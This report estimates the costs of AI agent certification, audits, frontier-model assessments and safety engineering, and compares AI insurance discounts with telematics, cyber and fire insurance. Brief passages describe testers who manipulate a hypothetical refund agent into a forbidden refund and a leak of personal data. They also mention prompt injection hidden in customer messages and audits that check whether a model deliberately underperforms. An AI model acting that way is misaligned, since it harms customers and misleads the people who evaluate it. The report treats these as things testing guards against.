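Certification adds labor costs. AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's listing for AIUC-1 support. The requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society, such as helping with cyberattacks. One requirement is that an outside tester check the agent for invented answers at least every three months.

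*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes the certification process. A company first decides which agent to certify. AIUC then compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and helps it fill the gaps. Next, AIUC tests the agent with realistic attacks, such as instructions hidden in a customer's message. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

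The newsletter Why You Should Join, in a promotional profile of AIUC, describes a hypothetical audit of a customer-support agent that can open tickets, issue refunds and read old chats. The testers talk it into a full refund that company policy forbids and get it to reveal a customer's personal data. The vendor adds policy checks to the refund tool, requires a person to approve large refunds and strips personal data from the stored chats. AIUC repeats the attacks until they fail. Meanwhile, the vendor sets up tamper-proof logs, names someone to approve each model change and writes incident-response plans, and the auditor samples its records to see whether it follows them.

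Schellman says all this typically takes four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* notes that AIUC gives that range on one page and five to ten weeks on another. The Trust Architects, a consultancy that manages the process for clients, allows 60 to 90 days for most customers and four to six months for larger programmes. The certificate lasts a year, and the certified company has to repeat the technical tests at least every quarter to keep it.

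AIUC doesn't publish its fees. The closest available figure is a guess by Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In the November 2025 episode *Underwriting Superintelligence*, he guessed that certification starts in five figures and reaches six for larger products, and AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist called the range "broadly correct". The fee is annual, and insurance costs extra. It is unclear whether the range includes the outside auditor's fee. The Trust Architects, for one, charges a retainer on top of the auditor's fee.

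The staff time needed depends on which safeguards the company already has. In the same interview, AIUC's other founder, Rajiv Dattani, said that its largest customer, with thousands of employees, needed only a few hours from its security team, plus time to collect evidence. Its smallest customer, with two or three employees, needed much more help to build the required safeguards, he said. For a company of three, four weeks of one person's time is a third of the company's labour for a month.

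Competition among auditors could bring fees down. Cabahu counted one accredited firm in February 2026. By November, Sensiba had full accreditation (Sensiba 2026), and BSI also offers the audit of operational controls (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). In October, AIUC also launched a joint certification with the AICPA, the American accountants' body (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

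Cheaper audits may also be weaker. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the vendor chooses its auditor and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already hurt the credibility of SOC 2, an older certification. The vendor also decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. If an insurer gives the same discount for a narrow certificate as for a broad one, vendors will have a reason to buy the narrow one.

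### Certifying the company

Two other certifications cover the company instead of the agent. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company's controls over the systems and data it handles for customers. Neither requires anyone to test an agent by attacking it. Fini, a software vendor, says that most regulated buyers eventually ask for certification of both the agent and the company. AIUC-1 avoids repeating the requirements of SOC 2, so a vendor whose customers want both has to pay for both.

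Almost all the published prices come from companies that sell advice, software or audits. For initial ISO/IEC 42001 certification, CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* gives $15,000 to $60,000 for small and mid-sized organisations, and ISO 42001 Consultant gives $22,000 to $61,000 for those with fewer than 100 employees. Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification* gives several thousand dollars to more than $75,000, excluding upkeep, and describes its data as anecdotal. Elevate Consult gives $150,000 to $600,000 for mid-sized enterprises, then $8,000 to $15,000 a year for follow-up audits. The gap is hard to interpret because the sellers define company size differently and may not count the same work.

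The audit itself is a small part of these totals. ISO 42001 Consultant estimates that a small company pays the certifier $4,000 to $8,000 and spends $10,000 to $25,000 on its own labour, $8,000 to $18,000 on consultants and up to $10,000 on new software. The other costs therefore add up to between four and seven times the certifier's fee.

For a SOC 2 audit in 2026, SOC2Auditors puts the auditor's fee for a start-up at $15,000 to $60,000 and the total first-year cost for companies with up to 200 employees at $40,000 to $200,000, with the fee often just 30% to 40% of the total. The cloud company Unikraft says the rest of its spending went towards improvements prompted by preparing for the audit. It wrote down policies that had been implicit, improved its monitoring and incident response, and automated more of its software testing. Some of this work would also help a company whose AI agent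 misbehaves.

### Complying with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds further costs, though many vendors avoid most of them. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The provider of an ordinary chatbot mainly has to make sure users know it is a machine. Wavect, a consultancy, says that most early-stage software start-ups fall into the lower risk tiers and that costs rise sharply for high-risk systems.

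When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, and a company using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The verification estimate now looks low. BSI's October price list, *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), lists a rate of €4,356 a day for examining a system's technical documents, data and models, with a minimum of three days, so that examination alone costs at least €13,068.

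Suppose a small company with one site also needs five days of assessment for its quality-management system, at €2,390 a day. With an application fee of €6,535 and the lowest annual management fee, €2,720, the first-year bill is €34,273, or about €29,000 after BSI's 15% discount for small businesses. When BSI published the list, it was still waiting for authorisation to do this work. The Act lets suppliers of most high-risk systems assess themselves, so many will not pay an outside assessor, though they still have to do the engineering and paperwork.

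A company has to meet these legal requirements whether or not its insurer rewards compliance. A discount may fairly reflect lower risk, but it fails the margin test unless the company would otherwise have broken the law.

### Assessing a frontier developer

An outside assessment of a frontier developer can cover much more than one product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first level, assessors test one system for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, and try to get past its safeguards. At the second, they also repeat some of the developer's own tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and ask staff whether the company follows its policies. The paper's co-authors include staff of AIUC and of several organisations that already test frontier models.

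| Level | Duration | Main access | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Early pilots complete |
| 2: Moderate | Months, at least | Training and testing records, safety documents, incident reports, interviews across the company | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3: High | Several years | The full internals of every model; authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
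| 4: Very high | Continuous | Everything needed to detect deliberate deception, including how the company uses its computing hardware | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expect higher levels to cost more because both the assessor and the developer must commit more staff. No standard price seems to be public.

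A rough estimate has to start from staff time, and the team sizes used here are guesses. Suppose a first-level assessment takes four specialists six weeks, or 120 working days in total. At BSI's technical review rate of about $5,000 a day, it would cost $600,000. A non-profit that covered only its staff costs, at $25,000 per person per month, would spend $150,000. If a second-level assessment takes six people four months, it would cost $2.4 million at BSI's rate and $600,000 at the non-profit's.

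Figures from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, suggest that these estimates are about the right size. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work (measuring capabilities, assessing risk and studying monitoring) could use about $5 million in 2026. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) said that its first Frontier Risk Report involved access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR spent the whole $5 million for risk assessment on that report, it cost $1.25 million per developer. But the $5 million was a fundraising target, and METR may have spent much less.

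Computing can add a great deal to these costs. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens in what it describes as a "brief" investigation of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. OpenAI paid for the tokens, which few outside assessors could have afforded.

### Fixing what the tests find

Testing makes a system safer only if someone fixes the problems it finds. Kvist says that in AIUC's first round of tests, some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time, and that the failure rate often drops by 90% after the tested company adds safeguards. That would reduce the worst cases to about 2.5%. AIUC sells these tests and measures the improvement with its own attacks, so the true gain may be different.

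No public source seems to price this engineering in detail. The table below gives illustrative figures for a small vendor with a refund agent like the newsletter's example, assuming an engineer costs $20,000 a month including overheads.

| Work in the first year | Engineer-months | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limits, and a screen where a person approves exceptions | 0.5 | $10,000 |
| Removing personal data from stored chats and answers | 1 | $20,000 |
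| Access controls and limits on automated requests | 0.5 | $10,000 |
| Logs, monitoring and alerts | 1 | $20,000 |
| Repairs after the quarterly retests | 1 | $20,000 |
| Total | 4 | $80,000 |

People also have to review the cases that the agent escalates. If the agent handles a million conversations a year and escalates 0.5% of them, and each takes five minutes to review, the reviewers work about 420 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs about $17,000. If the agent escalates 2%, the cost is about $67,000. Unlike most of the engineering costs, this one recurs for as long as the agent is in use and grows with the number of customers.

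With a $50,000 certificate and the lower review cost, the vendor spends about $147,000. The certificate is about a third of that, close to the auditor's share of the total cost of SOC 2.

Engineering tends to cost more than testing because the engineer has to block an attack and its many variations without refusing legitimate refunds, while a tester needs to find only one way to make the agent fail. The fix also has to keep working when the model changes. Labenz described a paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which human red-teamers eventually got past every defence they faced. A company can cheaply rerun last quarter's attacks, but its agent will probably pass. Paying skilled people to invent new attacks costs more but provides much better evidence.

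A discount is most likely to cover the costs of a company that already has good safeguards, like AIUC's largest customer, because it pays for the certificate but does almost no new engineering. Such a company also has the least left to fix, so a discount that covers only the certificate mostly rewards companies for precautions they already take.

### Will testing get cheaper?

Evaluations are becoming more expensive, but the price of matching a given benchmark score, such as the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, falls quickly once a model first reaches it. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier puts the fall at nine-fold to 900-fold a year, but adds that it may not continue at that rate. While it does, a vendor whose agent needs no new abilities can switch to a cheaper model and repeat its tests for a small fraction of the old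 price.

Testing the newest models thoroughly takes more computing. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that, on a set of cybersecurity tasks, one recent model could reliably complete those that take a skilled person about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens per task, and four-hour tasks when it had 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at the smaller budget would have badly underestimated what the model could do. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the larger budget raises the maximum cost of an attempt from $12.50 to $250.

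AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time the task takes a person. By its earlier estimate, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Together, these imply that testing the best models at the limit of their abilities takes roughly three to six times as many tokens each year. Falling prices don't offset this growth, because they apply to existing abilities, while evaluators of a new model have to pay for that model. Cottier guessed that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

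Vendors of simpler agents may avoid most of the increase. On a benchmark of health questions, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within the usual computing budget. Extra computing helped most on tasks where an agent could check its own work, such as coding and hacking. Kvist expects cheaper AI to make audits cheaper, although he thinks the number of known attacks will probably grow.

Free computing would barely reduce a small vendor's $147,000 total, because most of that money pays for people. If the vendor runs a $180 customer-service test eight times a quarter, the year's runs cost $5,760, or about 4% of the total.

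### What a company might spend in a year

The table below combines the published prices with guesses about staffing, so the totals are illustrative. The low, middle and high vendor cases all assume one agent, with a certificate costing $20,000, $50,000 or $100,000 and one, four or ten engineer-months of work. The middle case adds $20,000 for human review, and the high case adds $50,000.

In the low case, the large deployer certifies one agent for $100,000, uses two engineer-months and spends $50,000 on human review. In the middle case, it certifies three agents at $100,000 each, uses 12 engineer-months and spends $250,000 on review. In the high case, it certifies ten agents at $150,000 each, uses 60 engineer-months and spends $1 million on review. All three cases include annual ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The middle and high cases also include a third of the cost of introducing that standard ($300,000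 and $600,000 respectively), because that cost is spread over three years.

The frontier figures are for one model release, and a developer may have several in a year. They are based on assumed costs of $50,000, $400,000 or $2 million for computing and $150,000, $600,000 or $2.4 million for outside assessments. They also include an assumed six, 40 or 200 person-months of the developer's own staff time for tests and repairs, at $50,000 per person-month because frontier developers pay far more than most employers. A developer's whole safety budget would be larger because it also includes research.

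| | Tests, audits and certificates | Engineering and human review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vendor, low | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Small vendor, middle | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Small vendor, high | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| Large deployer, low | $110,000 | $90,000 | $200,000 |
| Large deployer, middle | $310,000 | $590,000 | $900,000 |
| Large deployer, high | $1.5 million | $2.4 million | $3.9 million |
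| Frontier release, low | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Frontier release, middle | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Frontier release, high | $4.4 million | $10 million | $14.4 million |

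## What did discounts for monitored driving achieve?

AIUC's co-founder cited car insurance as a precedent for safety discounts. It is a good test of the idea because motor insurers have offered drivers money for evidence of careful driving for about 25 years, and economists have been able to check what happened to the drivers' claims.

### How much monitored drivers save

In telematics insurance, also called usage-based insurance, a phone app or a device plugged into the car records hard braking, speed, mileage and time of day. The insurer converts this data into a score that raises or lowers the premium at renewal. Many insurers also give new customers a discount just for signing up.

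Discounts for monitored driving are much smaller on average than the advertised maximums. Consumers' Checkbook, an American consumer publication, reports offers of up to 30% or 40%, but the Consumer Federation of America (2025) points out that drivers get the maximum only by doing everything perfectly. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) reports average discounts at one large American insurer of 4.6% off the first six months for signing up, then about 7% off each later renewal. The average customer paid $632 for six months, so these discounts come to roughly $29 and $44. *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) found a larger lasting discount, averaging 12%, in data from a major insurer that never charged drivers more for taking part.

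Other insurers do charge some monitored drivers more. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) covers 16 insurers, which had enrolled about 13% of their policies in monitoring by 2023. That year, a new score lowered the premium at renewal for 31% of enrolled policies, raised it for 24% and made no difference to 45%. These figures are not enough to support the Consumer Federation's conclusion that most drivers did not save money, because they record only changes at renewal. The "no change" group includes drivers who kept last year's discount and those who enrolled too late in the year to have a renewal. Still, people who are unsure how well they drive clearly risk a higher premium by joining.

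### Do people drive better?

Jin and Vasserman followed more than a million customers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, when their insurer introduced the industry's first major monitoring programme. Only new customers could join, and they had to decide just before seeing their prices. Those who agreed received a device in the post and drove with it for 100 to 150 days. It beeped when they drove badly, and they could look up their trips online. The insurer told them the average renewal discount and its range, but not how much a given number of hard brakes would change their premium.

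Only 10% to 20% of drivers completed the programme, depending on the state and year. About a quarter of those who started dropped out, nearly all of them during a two-month grace period when the insurer showed them their projected discount.

Volunteers for such a scheme are probably careful drivers already, so a simple comparison with everyone else would exaggerate what monitoring does. Jin and Vasserman got around this by using the fact that monitoring stopped after the first six months. They compared each volunteer's claims during and after monitoring, and used the customers who had never been monitored to remove any general trend:

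effect of monitoring = (volunteers' claims after − during) − (other customers' claims after − during).

While the device was in the car, volunteers averaged 0.009 fewer liability claims per six months, 23% below their later rate. The device stayed in for an average of 142 days, so a full six months of monitoring would have cut claims by about 30%, the usually quoted figure. When the two economists repeated the calculation for later periods, when nobody had a device, the difference disappeared, as expected.

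In the first six months, volunteers made on average 0.014 fewer claims than similar customers who had declined monitoring. Changed behaviour accounts for 0.009 of that difference, or 64%, and the rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to sign up. Volunteers' scores also predicted their later claims. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth made 60% fewer claims than unmonitored customers, and the worst-scoring fifth made 40% more. AI insurers have no comparable evidence for any AI evaluation.

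Jin and Vasserman had no claims records from before their customers joined, so their 30% figure measures how much worse people drove once the device was gone. They looked for signs that drivers had learned lasting habits and found none. They also could not separate the effect of the discount from the effect of being watched. The result applies only to volunteers, and people who decline may be less able to improve. With about 15% of eligible customers taking part, monitoring prevented around 3% of new customers' liability claims for six months.

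Soleymanian and colleagues used daily sensor data to study how customers who enrolled in monitoring changed their driving. These customers came from a pool of more than 100,000 people who asked one insurer for a quote between 2012 and 2014. Over six months of monitoring, their hard brakes per day fell by an average of 21%, but their mileage did not change significantly. The difference makes sense, since braking earlier is almost no trouble for a driver, while driving less means giving up trips.

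These drivers received an immediate warning after a hard brake and a weekly email about their driving, so the feedback, rather than the discount, may have made them drive better. To test this, Soleymanian and colleagues compared states. Premiums are higher in "no-fault" states, where drivers claim on their own insurance for injuries, so a given percentage discount is worth more dollars there. Drivers in those states improved more. This is some evidence that money matters, though the states also differ in other ways. The study has no data on how anyone drove before getting the device, and hard braking is only an indirect measure of accident risk, so its findings are more convincing alongside the fall in claims than alone.

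### Who gets the benefit?

Monitoring a driver cost the insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study about $35, including the device, data transmission and marketing. The average liability claim cost the insurer about $3,300, so preventing 0.009 claims per driver saved it roughly $30 per driver, plus any savings on damage to the volunteers' own cars. The savings from better driving during the programme therefore roughly covered the cost of monitoring, but left little for the sign-up discount.

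The insurer earned that money back later by using the scores, which its competitors could not see. A driver who turned out to be 30% safer than expected would stay for a discount much smaller than 30%, because no other insurer knew to offer more. After monitoring ended, the volunteers made 22% fewer claims than unmonitored customers. The average discount was 7%. Claims took about half of this insurer's premiums, so by the formula for the largest affordable discount, a 22% difference would support a discount of 11% to 22%, provided the ordinary price did not already reflect some of that difference.

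Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme was worth $13.30 a year per driver, or 1.7% of the premium, averaged over all drivers whether or not they took part. Customers gained $11.60 and the insurer $7.90, while competitors lost $6.20 as their safer customers left. Almost two-thirds of the total came from better driving.

The economists also modelled why so few people joined. The average customer would have needed an expected gain of $93 to accept monitoring, because of the loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully or the bother of deciding. The discounts added up to only about $73 on average in the first year. In the model, charging unmonitored customers more to push them into the programme mostly drives them to competitors. An AI insurer that charges untested companies extra has the same problem as long as others, such as Testudo, will quote without a test.

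According to the model, the insurer would have made more money by offering a bigger sign-up discount and a smaller reward for a good score. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the research, says this change would have raised the total benefit from about $13 to about $21 per driver, because many more people would have joined.

In the model, if the law made the insurer share its monitoring scores, competitors could bid for the safe drivers, and monitored customers would pay less. But the insurer could no longer recover the cost of recruiting drivers into monitoring, so it would recruit fewer, and customers as a whole would be worse off. The data come from a period when this insurer had almost no competition in monitoring. By 2017 insurers with over 60% of the market offered similar programs, so the case for keeping scores private may be weaker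 now.

### The case for tracking everyone, and the objections

Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the boldest case for telematics as a safety measure in *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*. The paper puts the fall in fatal accidents at around 30%, which would be more than airbags achieve. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, mostly because of dangerous driving. Speed cameras change behaviour only near the camera, and seat belts and airbags make crashes less deadly but do little about recklessness. A tracking device monitors driving wherever the car goes, and it lets insurers price the things that cause accidents instead of proxies such as marital status and credit scores. Ben-Shahar argues that regulators who obstruct the technology are sacrificing thousands of lives to vague fears.

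The argument supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Jin and Vasserman's 30% reduction was in liability claims, very few of which involve a death, and it lasted only while the device was in the car. If 13% of drivers enrolled, as in Maryland, and their fatal accidents fell by 30% for as long as they were monitored, total deaths would drop by about 4%, or 1,600 a year. That would be a large benefit from an inexpensive device, but saving several thousand lives would require far more drivers to enroll and stay monitored.

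The objections to monitored driving concern privacy, secrecy, fairness and gaming. Consumer Reports, cited by Consumers' Checkbook, found that most large insurers require constant access to a phone's location and reserve the right to use the data when analysing a claim. Insurers rarely explain how they calculate scores. Some critics fear that location data will become a proxy for income. Ben-Shahar concludes that the benefits far outweigh these concerns. Gaming could reduce the benefits themselves. Consumer Reports' testers warned that a driver might roll through a stop sign to avoid a penalty for hard braking. Some drivers probably do, but in Jin and Vasserman's data claims fell too, so gaming cannot have cancelled out the improvement.

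California debated these arguments in 2026. It is the only state that does not let insurers use data on how people drive, other than their mileage, to set prices. Assembly Bill 311 would have let drivers opt in to sharing that data. According to CalMatters' *AB 311* (2026), the bill required written consent, barred insurers from penalising anyone who refused and limited what they could collect. Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026) adds that insurers could have used the data only to set car insurance prices.

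Opponents, including the state's insurance department, relied on Proposition 103, the 1988 ballot measure that governs insurance rates in California. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog argued that the measure makes everything that goes into a rate public, but telematics scores are private by nature. In *Oppose AB 311* (2026), a letter to the state senate, the Consumer Federation of America accepted that telematics showed some promise for safer driving but objected that the bill did not require tests for unfair discrimination.

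The senate's appropriations committee held the bill in August, which killed it for the year. Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, a road-safety group, as surprised. A senator on the insurance committee thought the likely reason was the cost to the insurance department, which expected to need 14 more staff and up to $3.9 million a year. *Bill that would have allowed insurers to track driving habits dies* (Darmiento, 2026) emphasises the opposition from consumer and privacy groups. Regulators would face the same work if insurers filed discounts based on AI test scores, because their staff would have to understand the scores.

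### Do the same conditions hold for AI agents?

A discount of a few dozen dollars changed how people drove because the insurer paid for the device and drivers only had to be attentive. A small AI vendor in the middle of the range of costs estimated earlier would spend about $150,000 a year on testing and safety engineering, at least three times the likely premium for a $5 million limit. A 7% discount on that premium won't persuade the vendor to hire an engineer.

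But some precautions with AI agents take almost as little effort as braking gently. A company can switch on its model provider's content filter, cap the refunds an agent may give, or remove the agent's permission to delete files, sometimes within an hour. A small discount could well persuade a company to take steps like these, especially if nobody there had thought of them.

Motor insurers' second advantage is that they see many more claims. A driver makes a liability claim only about once in ten years, not much more often than the vendor in the invented policy. But Jin and Vasserman's insurer had so many customers that the monitored ones alone made more than 10,000 claims, enough to show that the score predicted accidents. AI insurers have much less data, with only about 100 relevant lawsuits in the database that RAND examined.

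More customers would only partly solve this problem. A driving score stays useful after the monitoring device is removed, because a person who drives badly in spring will probably drive badly in autumn. But moving an AI agent to a new model is like replacing the driver, so the old score may no longer predict how the agent will behave.

Companies can get immediate feedback on some AI failures. For example, software can block an agent's attempt to issue a $5,000 refund and alert an engineer within seconds. Wrong advice that sounds confident and plausible is much harder to detect, and the company may not learn of it until the customer's lawyer gets in touch months later.

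Discounts suit AI agents better than drivers in one respect. Careful driving takes effort on every trip, and the effort lapsed when monitoring ended. A cap on the refunds an agent can issue keeps working until someone removes it, so even a one-off reward can produce lasting safety. Precautions that depend on people, such as reading logs or reviewing the cases an agent escalates, are more like driving. A company may carry them out well in the weeks before an audit and badly afterwards. AIUC's quarterly retests would catch some changes in the agent between annual audits, but they would not show whether its human reviewers were still paying attention.

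### Reading the meter at the model provider

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers get data directly from the companies that supply AI models and cloud computing, which is the closest equivalent to a device in the car. These companies already process their customers' requests, so they hold much of what an insurer would want to know. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurance to begin with frequent, labour-intensive audits and to move towards partnerships with these suppliers as it grows. Cowbell's option to connect a customer's AI tools to its scoring looks like an early step in this direction.

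Their list of useful data includes the model version, whether content filters are on, how often the provider blocks a request, and how often the customer changes the keys that give its software access to the model. It also includes which tools an agent uses and in what order. Several of these have rough counterparts in a car.

| In a car | Closest data from a model provider | What the insurer still can't see |
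|---|---|---|
| Mileage | Number of requests, and the amount of text processed | How much harm a single request could do |
| Hard braking | How often the provider's filters block something | Harmful answers that the filters miss |
| Speed | Payments, deletions and other high-impact actions | Limits and approvals in the customer's own software |
| Time of day | Type of work, such as customer support or financial advice | Whether the answers are correct |

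Usage data would help insurers set prices but probably wouldn't make agents much safer. Monitored drivers did not drive less, and a company is unlikely to give up profitable uses of an agent to save a little on insurance. Data on safeguards could do more for safety, because a company can respond by changing a setting. An insurer could also check the setting every day, so the company would have no reason to keep safeguards on only during a test.

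This kind of monitoring would cost even less than a device in a car because the provider already collects most of the data. Most deployments rely on three companies' models, so a few agreements could give insurers comparable records on thousands of customers. Those records would help insurers learn which readings predict claims, but only after claims had come in.

Companies could manipulate the monitoring data, as drivers can. A vendor might send its riskiest work to a different provider, or run an open model on its own computers, where the insurer's partner sees nothing. If an employee approved every payment without reading it, the records would still show human oversight of every payment.

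Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle for companies than privacy was for drivers. An AI agent's instructions can be a trade secret, and its conversations belong partly to the vendor's clients. Trout and colleagues suggest giving insurers anonymised summary statistics on agents' output, such as the share of answers that contain financial advice. Insurers could also promise that monitoring data will not affect how they handle claims, as in the programme Jin and Vasserman studied.

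The motor insurer paid to create its scores and had to keep them private to recover the cost, whereas a model provider creates usage records as part of its normal business. Sharing those records with every insurer should therefore do less to discourage their collection. But the provider would gain considerable influence over insurance prices, and it has reasons to prefer data that makes its models look safe.

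If insurers offered the 7% discount that monitored drivers got on average, a vendor paying AgentInsured's annual premium of $15,000 to $45,000 for a $5 million limit would save about $1,000 to $3,000 a year. That would pay for one to three days of work by an engineer who costs $20,000 a month, enough to connect the account, turn on the filters and tighten the agent's permissions.

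## Have discounts paid for prevention in cyber, property and nuclear insurance?

Drivers earned their discounts by driving more attentively, but businesses and homeowners usually have to buy something first, such as security software, sprinklers or a stronger roof. Most AI companies also have to spend money first. We can judge each purchase by how long the premium saving takes to repay its cost and whether losses fell afterwards.

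### Cyber insurance: from discounts to requirements

The cyber discount of up to 25% that Trout and colleagues cite goes to customers with excellent security. These customers have reliable backups, software that monitors each computer for intruders, and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

The 25% figure rests on three sources, and none of them seems to establish what a typical customer saves. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) studied documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate, and only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for particular security controls. Such filings can show the largest credit an underwriter may give, but not how many customers get it. *Post-incident audits on cyber insurance discounts* (Panda et al., 2019) modelled an insurer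 whose customers may exaggerate their security to get a discount. The third source is the cyber insurer Coalition's announcement of premium credits for customers who pay specialists to monitor their computers. Many states also cap schedule-rating adjustments at 25%, so the figure may partly reflect regulation as well as evidence about security.

For a small business, the discount rarely covers the cost of the controls. Suppose a company with 50 employees, each with a computer, pays $5,000 a year for cyber insurance. A 25% discount saves it $1,250. MFA and intruder detection would cost it $6,800 a year, at illustrative prices of $3 per user per month and $100 per computer per year. For the discount to cover both controls, the premium would have to be at least $27,200, or $7,200 for MFA alone. Some office software includes basic MFA at no extra charge. A company that uses it needs only some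 staff time, and the discount could cover the cost of that time within a year.

Avoiding uninsured losses gives a company a stronger reason to buy security controls than the discount does. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. Preventing such a breach therefore saves the business about $2.60 for every dollar it saves the insurer.

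Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, changed how insurers used these controls. In 2020 and 2021, claims rose to about two-thirds of US cyber premiums, and insurers raised prices. The broker Marsh reported an average US increase of 130% in the last quarter of 2021. After that increase, a company that earned a 25% discount still paid over 70% more than the year before. Insurers also began turning away companies without MFA.

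A discount could not have replaced the requirement to use multi-factor authentication (MFA), because the difference in risk was probably too large. Suppose an insurer charges $5,000 and takes 25% off for MFA. Expected claims are $2,000 a year for a company with MFA and $6,000 for one without. Before its own expenses, the insurer makes $1,750 on each company with MFA and loses $1,000 on each company without it. To keep claims at 60% of premiums, it would have to charge companies without MFA $10,000. Many would refuse to pay that, and those that accepted might be the ones hiding the most risk, so it is simpler to refuse to insure any company without MFA.

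However, checking that a customer meets a requirement is no easier than checking that it qualifies for a discount. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, over an application that greatly overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Cases like this give customers a strong reason to answer honestly, since they can lose the whole policy, not just the discount, if they give a false answer.

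Competition explains why insurers waited so long. Trout and colleagues argue that when cover is plentiful and cheap, an underwriter who insists on better security loses the customer to one who doesn't. They think earlier minimum requirements might have limited the ransomware surge. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) puts more weight on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected connections and gave criminals new ways to deceive people. The two explanations are compatible, because remote work made stolen passwords more useful to criminals and MFA defends against the use of stolen passwords.

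### Do the best cyber insurers prevent losses?

Trout and colleagues cite the spread in insurers' results as evidence that good underwriting and loss control reduce claims. In NAIC figures for the 20 largest cyber insurance groups, the quartile with the lowest loss ratios stayed more than 20% below the market. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware claims surged. Trout and colleagues also note that Corvus and Beazley, two specialists that help customers with security, report low loss ratios.

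These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the best quarter is by definition the five groups with the lowest loss ratios. It would beat the market even if every insurer were equally skilled. If the loss ratios of 20 identical insurers varied by luck alone, with a standard deviation of 22 points, the best five would beat the worst five by about 53 points on average. Luck must explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since large insurers' losses are averaged over many customers.

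The wider gap in 2020 also has a mundane explanation. If every insurer's claims rose by 40% while premiums stayed the same, a 53-point gap would grow to 74 points without any change in underwriting.

An insurer can also lower its loss ratio without preventing any losses, by raising prices or choosing safer customers. If it doubles its prices and the same customers stay and make the same claims, its loss ratio halves. If it turns away hospitals and schools with old computers, it has fewer claims, but those hospitals and schools are no safer. Trout and colleagues accept that selection and pricing matter but argue that they cannot explain everything. To separate prevention from selection, a researcher would have to follow the same companies before and after an insurer made them change their security, or compare them with similar companies that it didn't require to change.

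The insurer Allianz Commercial reported that losses at insured German businesses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This comparison at least includes uninsured companies. But insured companies may have been more careful from the start, and insurers were rejecting the weakest applicants during these years. Both would slow the growth in insured losses even if insurance prevented no attacks.

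Trout concedes that cyber insurers have usually collected enough premium to cover their claims, which suggests that they price the market as a whole fairly well but is little evidence that they charge each customer the right amount. Discounts depend on pricing individual customers accurately.

### Sprinklers, fire brigades and building codes

Home fire sprinklers save lives, but the insurance discount for them is small. Sprinklers in new American homes cost an average of $1.35 per square foot, or $2,700 for a house of 2,000 square feet, according to a 2013 study for the Fire Protection Research Foundation. The average discount was about 7% in the foundation's 2008 study. On an illustrative premium of $1,500, that saves $105 a year, which would recover the cost of the sprinklers in about 26 years.

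The discount for home sprinklers is small because the insurer pays for the house and its contents, while the main benefit of sprinklers is saving lives. The death rate per reported home fire is more than 80% lower where sprinklers are present, according to the National Fire Protection Association. A homeowner's policy does not pay for the family's deaths, so preventing them barely changes the insurer's expected loss. Even a perfectly accurate discount would therefore leave out the main benefit. California and Maryland instead require builders to install sprinklers in new homes.

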